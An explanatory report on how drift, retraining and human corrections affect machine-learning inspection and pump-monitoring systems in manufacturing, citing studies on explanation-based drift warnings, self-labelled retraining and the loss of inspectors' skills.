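Drift is a change, after training, in the data a system receives or in what those data mean. *On The Reliability Of Machine Learning Applications In Manufacturing Environments* (2021) lists sources of drift including tool wear, new materials, changes in earlier process steps, temperature, recalibrated sensors and differences between operators. Drift can be easy to overlook. *Trustworthy, responsible, ethical AI in manufacturing and supply chains* (2023) gives the example of a new supplier's raw material whose slightly different specification puts higher loads on a machine.

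Abbassi, Ben Braiek and colleagues (2024), in *Trimming the Risk*, describe two camera systems that got much worse during on-site testing. One checked the printing on popsicle sticks and the other checked glass bottles in boxes. The researchers, from Polytechnique Montréal and the inspection company Sycodal, measured performance with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is low if either is low. The last two rows below are calculated from their results:

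| | Sticks | Bottles |
|---|---|---|
| F1 in development | 93.2% | 93.3% |
| F1 on site | 45.7% | 76.6% |
| What had changed | A damaged ink dispenser smudged the prints | The lighting, and a new kind of mark on the glass |
| Errors with low confidence, in development | 39% | 41% |
| Errors with low confidence, on site | 30% | 7% |

The researchers chose these periods because the systems were doing badly, so the figures show how far performance can fall, not how far it usually does. The last row should concern any plant with a referral band, because an inspector who was referred the bottle system's low-confidence cases would have seen about two in five of its errors in development but only one in 14 on site.

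A filter that measured how much the images differed from the training images worked better, flagging 77% of the errors on bottles. But it flagged 59% of all the bottle images, and the system had classified more than half of the flagged images correctly. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) makes the more general point that only some changes in the data make a model worse. A plant should therefore treat a change in the data as a reason to audit more boards, not as proof that the system is failing.

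Simpler signals are also useful, such as average image brightness, the share of boards rejected or referred, and how often inspectors overrule the camera. An engineer can also photograph the same reference board every morning. If its score changes, the cause is probably the camera or the lighting.

The remedy depends on the cause. A dirty lens should be cleaned, for example, and Decker, Thon and colleagues (2024) point out in *Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance* that retraining is the wrong response to a defective sensor.

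Retraining can even hide a failure. In *Towards Differentiating Between Failures and Domain Shifts in Industrial Data Streams*, Wojak-Strzelecka, Bobek and colleagues (2026) studied this using a simulated steel rolling mill based on measurements from a real plant. When the mill starts rolling a different product, the sensor readings change abruptly, much as they do when a bearing fails. A model that automatically adapts to every change may learn to treat the failing bearing as normal. Their software therefore shows a specialist how the SHAP values changed, and she compares them with the raw signals and repair records before deciding what happened. In their example, the typical SHAP value for one motor current fell below zero when the failure began. They hypothesize that such changes help distinguish a failure from a change of product.

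### Whether explanations give earlier warning

A model's explanations could change before its results get worse. *Unified Shapley Framework to Explain Prediction Drift* (2021) gives the example of a camera that slowly rotates on a broken hinge. At first the predictions stay the same, but the model relies on different parts of the image. *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor* (2021) describes a commercial tool that tracks changes in feature attributions as an early sign of falling accuracy. But Decker and his co-authors wrote in 2024 that nobody knew when this signal was reliable.

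Szandala and Raczkowski (2026), in *Does the Explanation Drift Before the Guarantee?*, compared when a model's explanations changed with when its prediction sets stopped meeting their target. Prediction sets are lists of possible answers, designed here to include the right one 90% of the time. The study used graphs (networks of linked points), not factory data. The model could recognise a graph from either of two patterns, and they gradually removed first one pattern and then the other.

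A pump monitor could behave the same way if it can detect a failing bearing from either its knock or its temperature. As the vibration sensor works loose, the knock fades from the data and the model relies more on temperature. The alarms are still correct, but the explanations change, which gives the plant time to fix the sensor.

In runs of 130 steps, the explanations gave a median warning of 8 to 14.5 steps for four kinds of gradual change, but no early warning of a sudden change. For one of the gradual changes, the measure chosen in advance raised its alarm 14 steps too late, and the positive result comes from a second measure that the researchers added afterwards. The warning also depended on the model having a second pattern to fall back on. Of 30 models trained in the same way, 12 relied too heavily on one pattern, and their alarms typically came after the damage.

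The main measure also never raised an alarm when the background of the graphs became denser, even though the prediction sets missed their target in all 30 runs. A change in factory lighting might have a similar effect, because it alters the whole image without changing which part the model relies on.

The model's own uncertainty never gave early warning, so on this evidence explanations can change before scores do. But statistics on the input data did at least as well as explanations. With thresholds set to avoid false alarms on harmless changes, the best of these statistics gave a median warning of 8 steps, compared with 3 for the main explanation measure. However, the input statistics raised more false alarms on unchanged real data. A plant should therefore start with audits and simple checks on its data, and add explanation monitoring if it already calculates SHAP values for every alarm.

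### Recording and reviewing corrections

When a specialist overrules the system, her correction can become a training example. The software should save the original image or readings, the model version, the score, her verdict and the evidence for it. An X-ray showing that a part is sound is much stronger evidence than a specialist's judgment from a photograph. A second specialist should review any correction not backed by a measurement before it is used for training. *A conceptual model for interactive visual inspection and labeling* (Oppermann, Diamond and colleagues, Austrian Institute of Technology, 2025) also suggests marking corrections on a timeline next to other events. If most of them begin on the day someone replaced a lamp, the engineer knows to check the lighting.

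Corrections can make a model worse even when they are all accurate. Suppose inspectors recheck only the boards that the camera rejects. In 20 days they can correct 4,000 false alarms, but they never see the 200 defective boards that the camera passed. A network retrained on these corrections will tend to give doubtful boards lower defect scores and miss more defects. Adding the audited boards to the training data helps because they include some of the defects the camera missed.

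Maintenance records can cause a similar problem. If developers label every pump that didn't break down as healthy, they mislabel the pumps whose cracked bearings crews replaced in time. The retrained model then learns that the strong knock of a cracked bearing is harmless. Developers should label each pump by what crews found when they took it apart, and leave out cases that nobody examined.

Staff sometimes base corrections on their workload or on pressure from management instead of the condition of the equipment or product. A crew with too much work might close an alarm as "no fault found" without opening the pump, and an inspector under pressure to meet a shipping target might pass borderline boards. An inspector whose manager counts her disagreements with the camera might stop correcting it. An engineer can look for this by comparing corrections across shifts, comparing those made at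 the end of the month with earlier ones, and remeasuring a random sample. The agreement not to assess staff by their labels should cover corrections too.

### Testing the retrained model

Abbassi and colleagues show why a retrained model needs new tests. They retrained both camera systems on recent images, using the systems' own verdicts as labels. In another version, they first removed images that had low confidence or looked too different from the training data:

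| Model | Sticks, original test | Sticks, on site | Bottles, original test | Bottles, on site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 93.2% | 45.8% | 93.3% | 76.6% |
| Retrained on all its own labels | 91.7% | 48.8% | 80.2% | 71.4% |
| Retrained on filtered images | 88.0% | 59.7% | 93.8% | 79.1% |

Unfiltered retraining made the bottle system worse on both old and new images, because it treated its own mistakes as correct labels. Filtering helped, but about one in seven of the remaining images still had a wrong label. The on-site results may also overstate the retrained models' performance, because the test included images used in retraining.

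Abbassi and colleagues recommend using the filtered stick model because they expect future images to resemble the recent ones. That is doubtful, since they also recommend alerting the maintenance team, and once someone repairs the ink dispenser, the old model should work better again. The new model also falls short of the 90% that the engineering team required before testing a system on site. At ten seconds an image, an inspector could have labelled all 356 on-site stick images by hand in an hour.

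A plant can check a retrained model in four steps:

1. Test the old and new models on the same images or recordings, none of them used for training, and compare the results for each type of defect.
2. Choose the threshold again, because a score of 0.5 may no longer mean the same risk.
3. Repeat the tests of whether the explanations are faithful.
4. Run the new model alongside the old one for a few weeks without acting on its output, and have specialists examine the cases where the two disagree.

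The third step matters because an explanation of one model may not fit the model that replaces it. Ozechi (2026), in *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?*, trained new anomaly detectors on later periods of card-fraud data, then replaced the five inputs that each explanation ranked highest. Explanations from the old detector still identified inputs that mattered to the new ones, but less accurately than new explanations did. A reason stored in last year's work order may therefore no longer describe how the monitor works.

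### Keeping people able to work without the system

If the camera breaks down, the plant needs four inspectors who can still do the work. Before the plant installed it, each inspector saw around 25 defective boards a day. With the referral band, one inspector checks the 400 doubtful boards and the other three check none. The one who checks them no longer sees ordinary good boards or obvious defects, which may change her idea of what is normal.

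Oppermann and colleagues warn that workers may gradually lose the ability to question decisions and diagnose problems. Their position paper draws on two years of workshops and interviews with companies in the car, aerospace and coating industries. Their ten principles include keeping inspectors actively involved, building training into the software, and recording knowledge where people can use it without the AI. They did not measure whether inspectors had lost skill or whether the principles would prevent that loss.

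The closest evidence from professionals comes from medicine. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises a 2025 study, by Budzyń and colleagues, of doctors who used AI to find growths in the bowel. After the doctors began using AI routinely, their detection rate in examinations without it fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Critics replied that the patients before and after differed, that the study covered only 19 doctors, and that other measures of detection did not fall significantly. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2025) cites a case from accounting in which staff had used software to manage fixed assets for years. Their loss of skill became apparent only when the company stopped using the software.

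In a 2024 experiment, Buçinca and colleagues tested whether people could learn from contrastive explanations of an AI's choices. They asked 628 members of the public to choose the best exercise for fictional characters. Participants did five tasks alone, 14 with or without AI depending on their group, and then five more alone. An ordinary explanation gave reasons for the AI's choice. A contrastive one compared that choice with the answer a person was likely to give, for example by explaining why running suits someone better than pilates.

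| Help during the 14 tasks | Later tasks correct without help |
|---|---|
| None | 32% |
| AI with ordinary explanations | 39% |
| AI with contrastive explanations | 47% |

The contrastive group did significantly better than both others, while the groups in the first two rows did not differ significantly. On the circuit-board line, a contrastive explanation might read "This is a crack, not a scratch in the coating, because the line continues into the solder." The experiment was short and its participants were beginners, so it can't show whether such explanations would preserve an experienced inspector's skill over several years.

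Direct evidence from factories is missing. To get it, a plant would have to measure how well its inspectors and technicians work unaided before it introduces the system, then repeat the test every few months. The testing can also serve as practice. If each of the four inspectors spends half an hour a week checking 180 boards without the camera, including obvious defects and perfectly good boards, the plant pays for two hours of labour a week. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) describes how keeping a worker involved when the AI is better than she is lowers output now but builds skill that the company may need later. The inspectors can also take turns with the referred boards, and technicians can practise by writing down their own diagnosis before they see the monitor's.

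### A monthly record

Managers and specialists can follow all this on one page. For the plant with 50 alarms, it might look like this:

| Measure | This month | Agreed response |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms acted on | 50 | None needed |
| Old parts with damage, without damage, not examined | 20, 18, 12 | Examine at least 45 of 50 next month |
| Precision | Between 40% and 64% | Review the threshold if the lower figure is below 30% |
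| Failures without an alarm | 1 | Investigate every one |
| Damage found in parts replaced without an alarm | 1 of 15 | Investigate every one |
| Alarms that technicians dismissed, and how many turned out to be correct | 9, of which 2 | Discuss both cases with the crew |
| Changes to sensors, loads or suppliers | New impellers on two pumps | Take extra readings for a month |
| Model version and last full test | Version 4, tested in March | Test again after any retraining |
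| Correct diagnoses without the monitor | 16 of 20 | Add practice if below 15 |

A camera system needs the same page, with X-ray results in place of strip-downs. Specialists should fill in the findings and add a sentence on anything missing from the numbers, such as a week when nobody had time to open old bearings. The precision row should always show the full range, so that a manager who cuts the hours for strip-downs can see the range widen the following month.
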